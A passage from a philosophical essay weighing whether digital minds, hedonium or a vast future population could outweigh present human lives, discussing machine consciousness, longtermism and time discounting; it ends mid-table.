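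The best size for a mind is just as uncertain. Suppose wellbeing grows with the square root of the power a mind uses. Dividing 20 watts among a hundred small minds would then produce ten times as much wellbeing as giving it all to one. Shulman and Bostrom note that if wellbeing grows more slowly than power use, as it does here, the world's insects may already have a greater capacity for wellbeing than all of humanity. If it grows faster, the best plan would be to build a few giant minds. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size were exactly ours. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether a better mind would be more like a bee's or as large as a city, or how much of an improvement it would be.

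### How many digital minds, and how soon?

*Futures with Digital Minds* is the most direct attempt to forecast the growth of digital wellbeing. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including researchers on digital minds, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked how long after the creation of the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. Welfare capacity means how much a being can benefit or suffer. They asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, though the respondents' median estimate of the chance that any digital mind would exist by then was only 40 per cent.

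The median answers were five years to match a billion humans and ten years to match a trillion. Some respondents expected far slower growth, so the means were much higher, at about 89 years for a billion and 498 for a trillion, excluding those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

Using the lower estimate of the brain's computing, a trillion digital minds running at Frontier's efficiency would use about 7 per cent of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The ten-year forecast could therefore come true only with much better hardware or software, or with energy from space. If each mind used 20 watts, a trillion would need about 1/9,000 of that sunlight.

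The survey gives less support to the idea of individual minds with enormous capacities. Caviola and Saad asked what share of digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common was zero. Respondents mostly expected many minds rather than giant ones. Greater capacity also does not guarantee happiness, and a fifth of those who answered a question on the subject expected digital welfare to be negative on balance.

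In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller forecast the number of AI systems with visible traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. He estimated demand by going through possible uses one by one, and supply by projecting the growth of AI chips and assuming that digital minds would run on a small share of them. The methods suggested hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with a margin of error of several orders of magnitude.

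In Shiller's median case, the most common digital minds are virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. He assumes that a virtual friend runs for about six hours a week, so 28 of them add up to one mind that is always on, and a billion would amount to about 36 million full-time minds. He also thinks that demand for digital minds will limit their numbers more than the supply of chips will. People would be building these systems for companionship and work, which gives engineers no reason to get the most wellbeing from each joule.

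### Does a faster mind gain more?

Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than we do. They hold that the wellbeing in a longer life depends on how long it feels, not how long it lasts by the clock.

Even if they are right, running a mind faster does not increase the value produced per joule. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's argument that doubling a mind's speed takes nearly twice the hardware at first, and they expect the hardware required to rise more steeply near the limits of technology. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast therefore uses at least about a thousand times as much power. The extra years of experience go to a mind that already exists, so they count even on a person-affecting view. But on the total view, one fast mind produces no more value per joule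 than a thousand slow ones.

Felt time seems a better measure of wellbeing than clock time, and on that measure a mind's speed makes no difference to the efficiency discount. If wellbeing depended on clock time, the efficient policy would be to slow every mind down. A mind that ran at a thousandth of human speed would use roughly a thousandth of the power and gain just as much wellbeing each year. But it would take nearly three years to live through what felt like one day, and it is hard to believe that this would make the day a thousand times better, since the mind itself would notice no difference.

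### Comparing pleasures between kinds of mind

We can measure part of the gain in value per joule without comparing different kinds of mind. If engineers could copy a woman's brain into a computer that felt exactly what she feels and ran on 2 watts, they could run ten copies on the 20 watts her brain uses. Each copy would have the same experiences as she does, so we could count them. But this works only for human experiences produced with less energy. The extra value of a mind that enjoys itself more than any human can depends on how much its pleasure exceeds ours, which someone would have to estimate.

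The standard theory of choice gives no way to compare how strongly different beings want things, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge. Economists represent a person's preferences with numbers that predict how she will choose between gambles. The predictions stay the same if we multiply all the numbers by a thousand, so we can use the numbers to tell that she wants tea more than coffee, but not whether she wants tea more than a robot wants electricity.

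One remedy is to put every mind on the same scale, from its worst experience to its best. No mind could then be a super-beneficiary through intensity alone. Shulman and Bostrom object that on preference scales like this, a digital thermostat could count for as much as a person. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* nevertheless suggests that every mind capable of pleasure may have the same maximum. A commenter replied that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as her best pleasure, and another's 40 times. A common scale could not then match both people's best experiences, worst experiences and neutral points. The post's author conceded that this probably rules out the simple version of the idea.

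The same commenter proposed a way to compare some minds. Two identical brains should feel the same thing when they receive the same signals. If we make the neurons that cause pain less sensitive in one brain, it should feel less pain than the other. Engineers could apply the same method to a digital copy of a human brain, changing it in small steps that each made its pleasures stronger. We would have good reason to think the final mind felt stronger pleasures than the original. The method fails for minds with completely different designs, and it may fail when some changes strengthen an experience and others weaken it.

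Even where the comparison works, it may show only which mind feels more pleasure, not how much more. An improved mind that uses five times as much power as the original is more efficient only if it feels more than five times as much pleasure, and knowing that it feels more doesn't settle whether it feels that much more. Digital minds could plausibly feel more than we do, but nobody has a way to put a number on the difference for the formula.

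### Hedonium and dolorium

In his 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman imagines getting as much value as possible from each joule. He uses "computronium" to mean a lump of the most advanced computing hardware. Hedonium is computronium built for pleasure, and its opposite, dolorium, is computronium built to produce as much pain as possible per unit of energy. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium* credits Shulman with introducing the term "hedonium". The entry adds that some people use "utilitronium" for the same thing, while others use it for matter that produces the most of whatever is good, such as satisfied preferences.

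Shulman proposed that a hedonistic utilitarian could estimate the value of settling the galaxy as roughly the expected amount of hedonium times H, the pleasure it produces per joule, minus the expected amount of dolorium times D, the pain it produces per joule. He argued that H and D are probably equal. Pain may be stronger than pleasure in animals because strong pain was more useful in evolution, but that would not limit the pleasure an engineer could design hedonium to produce. If H and D are equal, the future is good so long as it contains somewhat more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thought that even quite weak benevolence could be enough for that.

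The result is sensitive to this assumption. Suppose a civilisation spends 60 units of energy on hedonium and 40 on dolorium. If H and D are both 1, the total is 20. If D is 2 instead, the total is minus 20, which is worse than an empty universe. Someone who gives pain twice the moral weight of pleasure would also get minus 20, even with H and D both at 1.

In a comment on the essay, the writer Gwern doubted the symmetry because far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and because it is easy to cause terrible pain by stimulating nerves but hard to cause great pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution had tied pain to injury, and that artificial minds need not be built the same way. His reply explains why pain is easy to cause in us, but it does not show that pain and pleasure would be equally easy to produce in a machine. Another commenter predicted that the amounts of hedonium and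 dolorium would rise together, because if a powerful group wanted hedonium, its rivals could threaten to make dolorium to extort resources from it.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) made the more basic objection that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He asked readers to imagine a "fearon", a unit of fear, and a "pridon", a unit of pride. Nobody can say whether a joule produces more fearons or more pridons until someone defines the units, and he thinks the same may be true of pleasure and pain. One academic proposal takes the unit to be the smallest difference that a person can notice. But hardware that produced as many noticeable differences as possible could score very highly without seeming to suffer much, so we might not accept its score.

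Knutsson's objection affects hedonium, whose supposed advantage consists entirely in units of pleasure, but not the comparison between the woman and her ten copies, where we can count lives instead. He also points out that the pleasure in hedonium need not be especially intense. A hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum, and a vast number of mild pleasures might add up to more than a few overwhelming ones. For the same reason, H could equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure.

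In a footnote, Knutsson notes that H and D measure only what hardware produces from the energy it uses, and leave out the cost and difficulty of creating the hardware and its software. He suggests that hardware for suffering may be cheaper or easier to build. If it cost half as much, a civilisation whose factions spent equal sums on the two would have twice as much dolorium as hedonium. Running all of it would then produce a negative total even if H equalled D. The faction that wanted hedonium would have to spend more than twice as much as the other for the total to be positive, and weak benevolence might not be enough for that.

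## Would the converted matter experience anything worth having?

Every estimate of value per joule so far has assumed that it is above zero. If digital minds feel nothing, it is zero, and because the terms of the formula multiply, more sunlight or better hardware cannot make up for that. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society with economic miracles and astonishing technology but nobody there to benefit, which he compared to a Disneyland without children.

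The Substrate premise leaves open whether any computer could feel, so the argument also needs computational functionalism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defines this as the view that computations of some kind are enough to produce consciousness. He thinks it is probably false, and defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

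### Swapping neurons for chips

The philosopher David Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that a silicon brain could feel. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagines watching a basketball game with a throbbing headache while silicon chips gradually replace all his neurons. Each chip takes in and sends out the same signals as the neuron it replaces, so his behaviour never changes.

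Suppose the silicon brain at the end feels nothing. Then his experience either vanished all at once or faded. If it vanished at once, replacing a single neuron took him from rich experience to none, and swapping that neuron back and forth would switch his experience on and off. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law of nature involves such a sudden jump.

If experience faded as chips replaced neurons, someone would be halfway through the change, and Chalmers calls him Joe. Bright red shirts look tepid pink to Joe, and his headache is only a twinge. Yet he still raves about the bright red and complains about his head, because the chips send the same signals to his mouth as the neurons did. Joe is conscious and rational, and his brain functions normally, but he is wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience would not fade,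 and the silicon brain would feel just what the original felt.

He presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen replies by appealing to vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, and some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. If consciousness is similar, some brains in the middle of the series may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. We would then not have to choose between a sudden loss of consciousness and a Joe who is definitely conscious and definitely wrong about his own experience.

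Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion covers only systems with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain. It would apply to the ten copies engineers made of the woman's brain, but not to hedonium, which needn't resemble anybody's brain, or to a mind whose designers had cut out steps to save energy. So the argument helps least with the most efficient designs, which are the ones that make human lives look wasteful.

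### Seth's case for life

Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks the experiment fails at the first chip. He cites the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear metabolic waste. A perfect replacement would need a metabolism too, and silicon is a poor material for one. Chalmers could answer that the neighbouring neurons receive only the signal, so a chip could calculate when the waste would have built up and fire at that moment. But this works only if signals between neurons are all that matters, and Seth thinks electromagnetic fields and drifting neurotransmitters may matter as well. A chip that reproduced all of those would already be much like a neuron.

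He has broader reasons for doubting that a brain is a computer. The same program can run on many machines, but what a brain's neurons do is hard to separate from what they are. An algorithm also stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years pass between its steps, while a living body has to resist decay at every moment.

Seth also points out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated adding machine does add. As he acknowledges, a simulated brain would be conscious if consciousness is a computation, so the example doesn't show whether consciousness is more like rain or addition.

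Seth's positive case starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals. The brain's main job is to keep the body alive, so many of its predictions concern things like heart rate and blood oxygen. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are what these predictions feel like from the inside. They would feel good or bad because they track whether things are going well or badly for the body. He says he has no conclusive argument for this and that biological naturalism is a minority view. He also notes that everything most people agree is conscious is alive. This is weak evidence, since until recently everything that could hold a conversation was alive too.

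Seth's theory is a particular problem for hedonium, because pleasure is among the experiences the theory links most closely to a living body. On this theory, a computer with no body to keep alive would not feel the pleasure it was built to produce. Its builders could try living tissue instead, and Seth worries more about accidental consciousness in brain-like tissue grown from stem cells than in new chatbots. But tissue needs nutrients and oxygen, so the gains from better chips would disappear, leaving only the gain from feeding minds more efficiently than farms do.

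In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build them into machines. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Either way, we couldn't assume that the cheapest hardware would be conscious.

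Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, go further and propose that researchers should assume by default that AI is not conscious. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) objects in *Unconscious by default?* that they count everything a system does as intelligence and then warn us not to mistake intelligence for consciousness, so no discovery about a machine's abilities could count as evidence that it is conscious. He also thinks it is arbitrary to suspect that consciousness depends on biology without suspecting the same of planning or imagination. His criticism of the default seems fair, but it gives no positive reason to think that silicon can feel.

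Fleming raises another possibility, that moral status depends on biological features such as frailty and the need to keep oneself alive, rather than on the mental functions we associate with consciousness. A machine could then have all of those functions and still have no moral claim on us, which would weaken the argument from value per unit of matter.

### Can anyone test for it?

Research from 2025 and 2026 offers ways to gather evidence about consciousness in AI, but no conclusive test. Asking an AI whether it is conscious provides little evidence. *AI and Consciousness: Shifting Focus Towards Tractable Questions* (2026) points out that developers train current systems to imitate what people write, including what they write about their feelings, so a moving description of sadness may be only role-play.

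Judging whether a machine is conscious by its behaviour has a similar problem. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) observes that most animals would fail a test based on human behaviour, because they can't talk about their experiences. There is also no AI known to be conscious that researchers could use to check whether a test works.

A third method starts from scientific theories of consciousness. Researchers identify the features that are important in each theory and look for them in the machine. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) says that these indicators can inform how confident we should be that a particular system is conscious. But the 2026 paper on tractable questions notes that they provide evidence assuming that computational functionalism is true. Someone who doubts that silicon can feel will therefore learn little from a computer that has every indicator.

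Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, try to avoid relying on one theory of consciousness by combining a range of them in a probabilistic model. They find that the evidence is against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively, and that the evidence against simpler AI systems being conscious is much stronger.

It would be harder to tell whether hedonium feels anything than whether a chatbot does. Hedonium wouldn't speak or act, and it might not even be able to notice its own states, since anything that used energy without adding pleasure would be waste. Even perfect hedonium could therefore do as badly on every test for experience as circuitry that feels nothing.

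### Convert now or wait?

Suppose a civilisation finds an empty star system. It could settle ordinary living people there, whose lives would have a total value of 1, or irreversibly convert the matter into digital minds, which would be worth 100 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. To illustrate the uncertainty, we can use a figure from Chalmers, although he was answering a slightly different question. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) reports that in 2023 Chalmers had about 25 per cent confidence that AI would be conscious within a decade.

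Converting now has an expected value of 0.25 × 100, or 25, while settling people has a value of 1. Maximising expected value therefore favours conversion, even though it will probably leave the system with nobody in it. It favours conversion over settlement whenever the chance of consciousness is above 1 per cent.

The civilisation could also wait until researchers find out whether such minds are conscious. It would then convert the matter if they are and settle people if they aren't. Let *d* be the share of the digital minds' value that the delay would cost:

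> value of waiting = 0.25 × 100 × (1 − d) + 0.75 × 1 = 25.75 − 25d

This is more than 25 as long as *d* is below 3 per cent. (Delay would cost the human settlers something too, but too little to change the answer much.) More generally, if *p* is the chance that the minds are conscious and *V* is their value if they are, waiting is better when

> d < (1 − p) ÷ (p × V)

The table gives the cost of delay at which the answer flips. At any higher cost, converting now is better.

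| Chance that the minds are conscious | If they would be worth 100 | If they would be worth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.09% |
| 25% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 0.0011% |

The formula also implies that the more efficient the minds are expected to be, the less certain a utilitarian needs to be that they would be conscious before converting matter now. If waiting loses 1 per cent of the value, converting now is better once the probability of consciousness exceeds 50 per cent for minds worth 100, but only about 1 per cent for minds worth 10,000.

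Wasted starlight is a poor reason to hurry, though. Bostrom estimates that cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, which implies that each year of delay loses less than a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, even with minds worth 10,000 and a 25 per cent chance of consciousness, the civilisation could wait 300,000 years.

The more serious drawback of waiting is that the chance to convert may disappear. A 3 per cent risk of losing it for good reduces the expected value as much as a delay that wastes 3 per cent of the value. Research may also fail to settle whether computers feel. If it has only a one in ten chance of success, and the civilisation would convert anyway after a failure, the most that waiting can be worth falls from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Someone who thinks we will never know therefore gets almost no benefit from waiting,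 and has to decide whether to convert without knowing.

The possibility of suffering makes waiting much more attractive. Suppose the 25 per cent chance of consciousness includes a 5 per cent chance of minds so miserable that their lives are worth −100. That proportion, one in five, is borrowed from the share of Caviola and Saad's respondents who expected digital welfare to be negative. Converting now is then worth 20 − 5, or 15. If research could reveal the misery in advance, waiting would be better even if 28 per cent of the value were lost by doing so.

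### Bliss or lives?

Even if the new minds would be conscious, the calculation assumes that what makes a life good can fit into a small amount of matter. This is easiest to believe on hedonism, since a strong pleasure might need only a little hardware. Other theories count friendship and achievement as good in themselves. Friendship requires at least two minds that remember each other, and achievement takes time and a difficult task, so on these theories some of the hardware that a hedonist would remove helps make a life worth having.

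In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe that hedonists and their opponents mostly agree today about how to help people, because health and education tend to bring both happiness and other goods, such as friendship and achievement. Advanced technology could end this agreement by producing "happiness machines" that exist in bliss with no autonomy or growth. If friendship and achievement matter in themselves, a universe of these machines loses almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, a universe of rich and varied lives could be a tremendous waste, because the same resources could have run happiness machines.

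Tiny or short-lived minds also do badly on a critical-level view, which counts only the wellbeing above some positive level in each life and subtracts any shortfall. If the level is 10, a million brief lives with a wellbeing of 2 each have a total value of minus eight million, even though every one is happy. On the total view, their value is plus two million. Anyone who wants to create as many small pleasures as possible therefore has to reject critical levels.

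David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, compares two ideals of a blissful future. In the "utilitronium shockwave", probes spread uniform bliss at close to the speed of light. In the other, which he calls gradients of bliss, minds always feel wonderful, but how wonderful they feel varies with events. Their low points could still be richer than our best moments. Pearce says in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that the shockwave appeals to almost no one, partly because people expect that the bliss would not be theirs.

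He doubts that this is a good reason. People rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long, or that they lose their sense of who they are during it. But people who enjoy losing themselves for a minute expect to come back, so their enjoyment is little evidence that they would want to lose themselves permanently.

Pearce himself objects to uniform bliss on practical grounds. A mind that feels equally good whatever happens can't use its feelings as a guide, so it can't look after itself or learn. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, Pearce (2017) says that electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes, but that people who lived this way wouldn't want to raise children. He concedes that robots might one day do all the necessary work, in which case his objection would no longer apply. Hedonists, who value the ability to perceive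 and understand only for the pleasure it makes possible, would still disagree with those who think that delight in a friend is better than equally strong delight that isn't about anything.

Pearce thinks classical utilitarianism seems to require turning all accessible matter into utilitronium, including humans and other animals. He is not a classical utilitarian, and believes preventing pain should always come before creating pleasure. He is also sceptical that ordinary computers will ever be conscious in any interesting way. As a compromise, he suggests surrounding a small island of intelligent, blissful minds with a universe of utilitronium.

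### Would a second identical mind add as much?

Someone who wanted the most value from each joule would find the best design for a mind and copy it as many times as possible. On the Addition premise, each copy adds as much as the first. A good reason to accept this is that a pleasure feels no weaker when another mind is having an identical one. Pain is an even stronger example, since it would be monstrous to start up an exact copy of a mind in agony and say that this did no harm because the world already contained that agony.

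People who value variety can accept all this about how the copies feel and still think something is missing. A library with a million copies of the best novel is worse than one with a million different good books, even though duplication doesn't make any single copy worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a future of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible, could lose almost all value if diversity matters.

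The total value of many identical minds depends on how quickly the value of each extra copy falls. If the second copy adds half as much as the first, the third adds a third as much as the first, and so on, a trillion copies would be worth about 28 times as much as one. If each copy adds half as much as the one before, the total would never reach twice the value of the first. On either rule, the eight billion different lives on Earth could easily be worth more than a galaxy filled with copies of one perfect mind.

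Pain is a problem for both rules. If copies of a pleasure lose value but copies of a pain count in full, then on the milder rule a trillion identical blissful minds can't make up for 29 minds in equally strong pain. If copies of a pain also count for less, the monstrous excuse is partly right. A better option is to count every experience in full and treat variety as a separate good, but variety would then have to be worth a great deal to outweigh a trillion blissful minds.

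Engineers could also give each mind a slightly different pleasure with little extra hardware. A defender of variety would have to explain why a trillion slightly different pleasures are not varied enough. The obvious explanation is that the differences have to matter to the minds themselves, as differences in friends and projects do, and supporting differences of that kind takes more hardware.

### How far do the best uses outstrip the rest?

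On what MacAskill and Moorhouse call linear views, the best achievable value rises in proportion to resources, so twice as many galaxies, used equally well, are twice as good. They estimate that we could affect 20 billion galaxies. On these views, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value if nobody put the other galaxies to very good use.

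On linear views, how each galaxy is used matters just as much. Some arrangement of matter must produce the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to know what it is. It could be as large as a planet with a history that spans epochs, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

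They think the best uses are probably far better than almost all the others, because value per unit of cost seems to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases far exceed the rest, as with personal wealth. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as strong as their second most intense.

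A human brain uses roughly 20 watts whether the person is in love or waiting for a bus, so the value of human experience per joule already varies greatly. But people's memories of their most intense moments are an unreliable measure of that variation, and we can't infer from them how much better a machine's experiences could be.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that even uncertainty about the tail gives our expectations a fat tail. If there is a one in ten chance that the best use of matter is a million times as good as an ordinary one, its expected value is at least 100,000 times as high. That is a strong reason to look for the best use, but it doesn't show that the best use is hedonium. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that filled the universe with hedonium and then discovered that friendship mattered would have lost nearly all the value it could have created.

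MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, who live on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose. Linear views also imply that a guarantee of this utopia is worse than a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future with extinction otherwise, which many people will find hard to accept.

Alternatively, value may have an upper limit. A limit on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference. The universe probably contains so much else of value that humanity could change the total only slightly, and over that small range value would rise almost in proportion to what humanity added. A low limit on the difference humanity can make would help the people now on Earth much more, because a flourishing solar system could then achieve most of the value available, and converting inhabited land would add very little.

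MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such a limit is plausible. If it applies to good and bad things separately, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars could lose more than half its potential value because of suffering around one of them. If it applies to the balance of good and bad, one utopian star system could raise a future of otherwise evenly balanced joy and misery from worthless to nearly ideal. Both results are strange, but perhaps no stranger than giving up a certain utopia for a gamble with a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction.

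Even if a linear view is right, a future worth a small fraction of the best possible one can be very good. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best may sound barren when it isn't. People in the common-sense utopia have the same friendships and pleasures regardless of what others could have done with a neighboring galaxy.

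### Pluralists can rank by efficiency too

It would be a mistake to think that only hedonists can compare uses of matter. Someone who values happiness, variety and autonomy can still ask which arrangement produces the best combination. Forethought's essay suggests that the value of a future may be more like a product of such factors than a sum, so that failing badly on one ruins the whole. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and three societies use the same resources:

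| | Happiness | Variety | Autonomy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Human society | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Well-designed digital society | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

On these invented figures, hedonium comes last by a long way, but the digital society scores almost six times as high as the human one. Pluralism therefore gives a reason to reject hedonium, but a pluralist who cares about humanity's survival needs some other reason to object to a society of super-beneficiaries with friends, projects and freedom.

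However, some of the goods on a pluralist's list do not grow with the amount of matter. Another galaxy full of friends would add more friendship, but if discovering a theorem is valuable because someone now understands it, proving it again on a billion more planets may add almost nothing. The more of what matters is like the theorem rather than the friendship, the weaker the reason to convert another galaxy, let alone the Earth.

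## How does the size of the future shrink the weight of present lives?

The scale discount depends on how many people could ever live, not on how efficiently they would use matter. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost each second because humanity has not yet settled space.

### Ten trillion lives a second

He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and used three rough figures:

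- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- The resources of one star could power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer.

Dividing a star's computing power by a brain's gives 10²⁵ digital minds per star, or 10³⁸ across the supercluster. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ potential lives. A century lasts about three billion seconds, so the loss per second is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

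Bostrom also gave a figure that doesn't depend on digital minds. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. Both calculations count lives that never begin, rather than deaths, and he assumes those lives would have been worth living.

The digital total is 10¹⁵ times the biological one because it assumes computers that capture nearly all of a star's output, while the biological estimate assumes a single Earth-sized population per star. More efficient brains explain none of the gap. If the average star were as bright as the Sun, each digital mind would have about 39 watts to run on, roughly twice what a human brain uses.

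All the inputs are imprecise. Using Ma and Guo's maximum for the brain's computing power would cut the number of digital lives by a factor of about 60, but would still leave more than 10³⁶ a century. Bostrom thinks the exact numbers matter less than the fact that they are huge.

### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

Even if each second of delay loses ten trillion potential lives, Bostrom concludes that preventing catastrophe matters more than hurrying. A delay loses part of the future, while a catastrophe can destroy all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions might bring settlement forward by only years or decades. If the resources lasted exactly a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste one per cent of them. In expectation, that is as bad as raising the risk of never using them by one percentage point. Because galaxies last longer than a billion years,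 Bostrom says that lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a ten-year pause for safety work is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

In the title of Bostrom's paper, "astronomical waste" refers to the cost of delay. According to an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, many writers now use the phrase for what we would lose by never expanding.

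The exchange rate assumes that the stars will still be available after a delay. If another civilisation were expanding towards the same galaxies, a delay of ten million years could reduce the future's value by far more than one per cent. Bostrom mentions such rivals only in a footnote, as a reason to be less certain about regions beyond the supercluster.

He also defines the existential risks he wants to prevent as those that could annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, which is not quite the same as human extinction. If machines replaced us and filled the galaxies with good lives, his definition would not require him to count that as a catastrophe. He might have to count it as one if humanity could never leave Earth, even if people lived there contentedly until the Sun made it uninhabitable. *The case for strong longtermism*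 (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) similarly uses "human" to cover any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. Someone who reads that these philosophers want to save humanity could easily think they are promising more than they are.

### What shrinks is the share

On the total view, a nurse's life is worth as much in a universe with 10³⁸ other people as in a universe with none. If she is drowning and the future doesn't depend on whether anyone pulls her out, its size gives nobody a reason to leave her there. Her share of all the value there could ever be is minute, but that matters only when saving her competes with something that changes the odds of a large future. For someone who maximises expected value, the rule for such trades is:

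> accept the loss of N lives if (change in probability) × (lives in the future) > N

Suppose a ship full of happy digital minds is about to leave Earth and, if it succeeds, will found a civilisation of 10²⁴ lives. An extra shield would raise its chance of success by one in a hundred trillion, but making the shield would poison everyone on Earth. The added chance is worth ten billion lives in expectation, which is more than the 8.3 billion people on Earth, so the rule favours making the shield. Yet the chance that the shield makes the difference is smaller than the chance of tossing 46 heads in a row.

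Greaves and MacAskill give three estimates of how many lives to expect in the future. For each estimate, the table shows how large a change in probability would outweigh everyone now alive.

| Expected future lives | What the estimate assumes | Change that outweighs 8.3 billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 1 in 12,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | For example, a one in a billion chance of settling the Solar System | 1 in 120 million |
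| 10²⁴ | Their main estimate, which they consider a minimum | 1 in 120 trillion |

In practice nobody could measure an effect as small as the shield's, and a guess about whether it was good or bad would be as likely to be wrong as right. The example also works only because the ship no longer depends on us. As long as the future depends on people now alive, killing many of them would probably lower the chance of a good future by far more than one in a hundred trillion. For now, the same arithmetic therefore makes present people extremely valuable as a means to that future. This protects them, but only until somebody else could bring it about.

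### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill take to begin about a century from now. They defend it mainly as a view about how to spend money. Their benchmark is mosquito nets, which save about one life from malaria per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate how many future lives $100 would add in expectation if spent on reducing the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster.

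| Spending $100 on | If we expect 10²⁴ lives | If we expect 10¹⁸ | If we expect 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With either of the larger futures, all three beat mosquito nets. If humanity never leaves the Earth, only AI safety does, and its figure has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that a billion dollars of careful spending would cut that chance by one hundredth of its size. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates.

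Most effects of what we do fade within decades, but Greaves and MacAskill argue that extinction is a persistent state. A species that dies out does not come back, and one that survives may last a very long time, so a small increase in the chance of survival now can matter for millions of years.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider a harder worry, that we may not know what matters most. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would not have thought of bringing the scientific revolution forward, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. They reply that people in any period can only act on their best estimates, leaving some room for possibilities they haven't thought of. This is a fair defence of asteroid surveys, which do little damage if the estimate is wrong. It is much less reassuring when a plan would take lives, because the medieval longtermist's victims would be dead even if the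 estimate had been reasonable.

Their central comparison considers only benefits to the far future that come without net harm in the near future. It therefore supports paying for asteroid surveys instead of mosquito nets, even though this leaves some people to die of malaria. Whether it could ever support the shield depends on what people may do to one another, which is a separate question.

### What if later lives count for less?

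Time discounting would be a simple way to protect people alive today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument would fail under even a modest discount rate.

Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting because a broken leg hurts as much in one century as in another. At one per cent a year, one death today would be as bad as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, so a government could justify saving one life today by burying nuclear waste that would leak and kill thousands of people then. At the same rate, someone alive a thousand years ago could have counted all 8.3 billion of us as equal to about 400,000 of their contemporaries. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent of the economists who specialise in the subject favoured a rate of zero.

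Even a small discount rate greatly reduces the weight of lives in the distant future. The table shows how soon a future population would have to live to count for more than everyone alive today.

| Future population | At 1% a year | At 0.1% a year |
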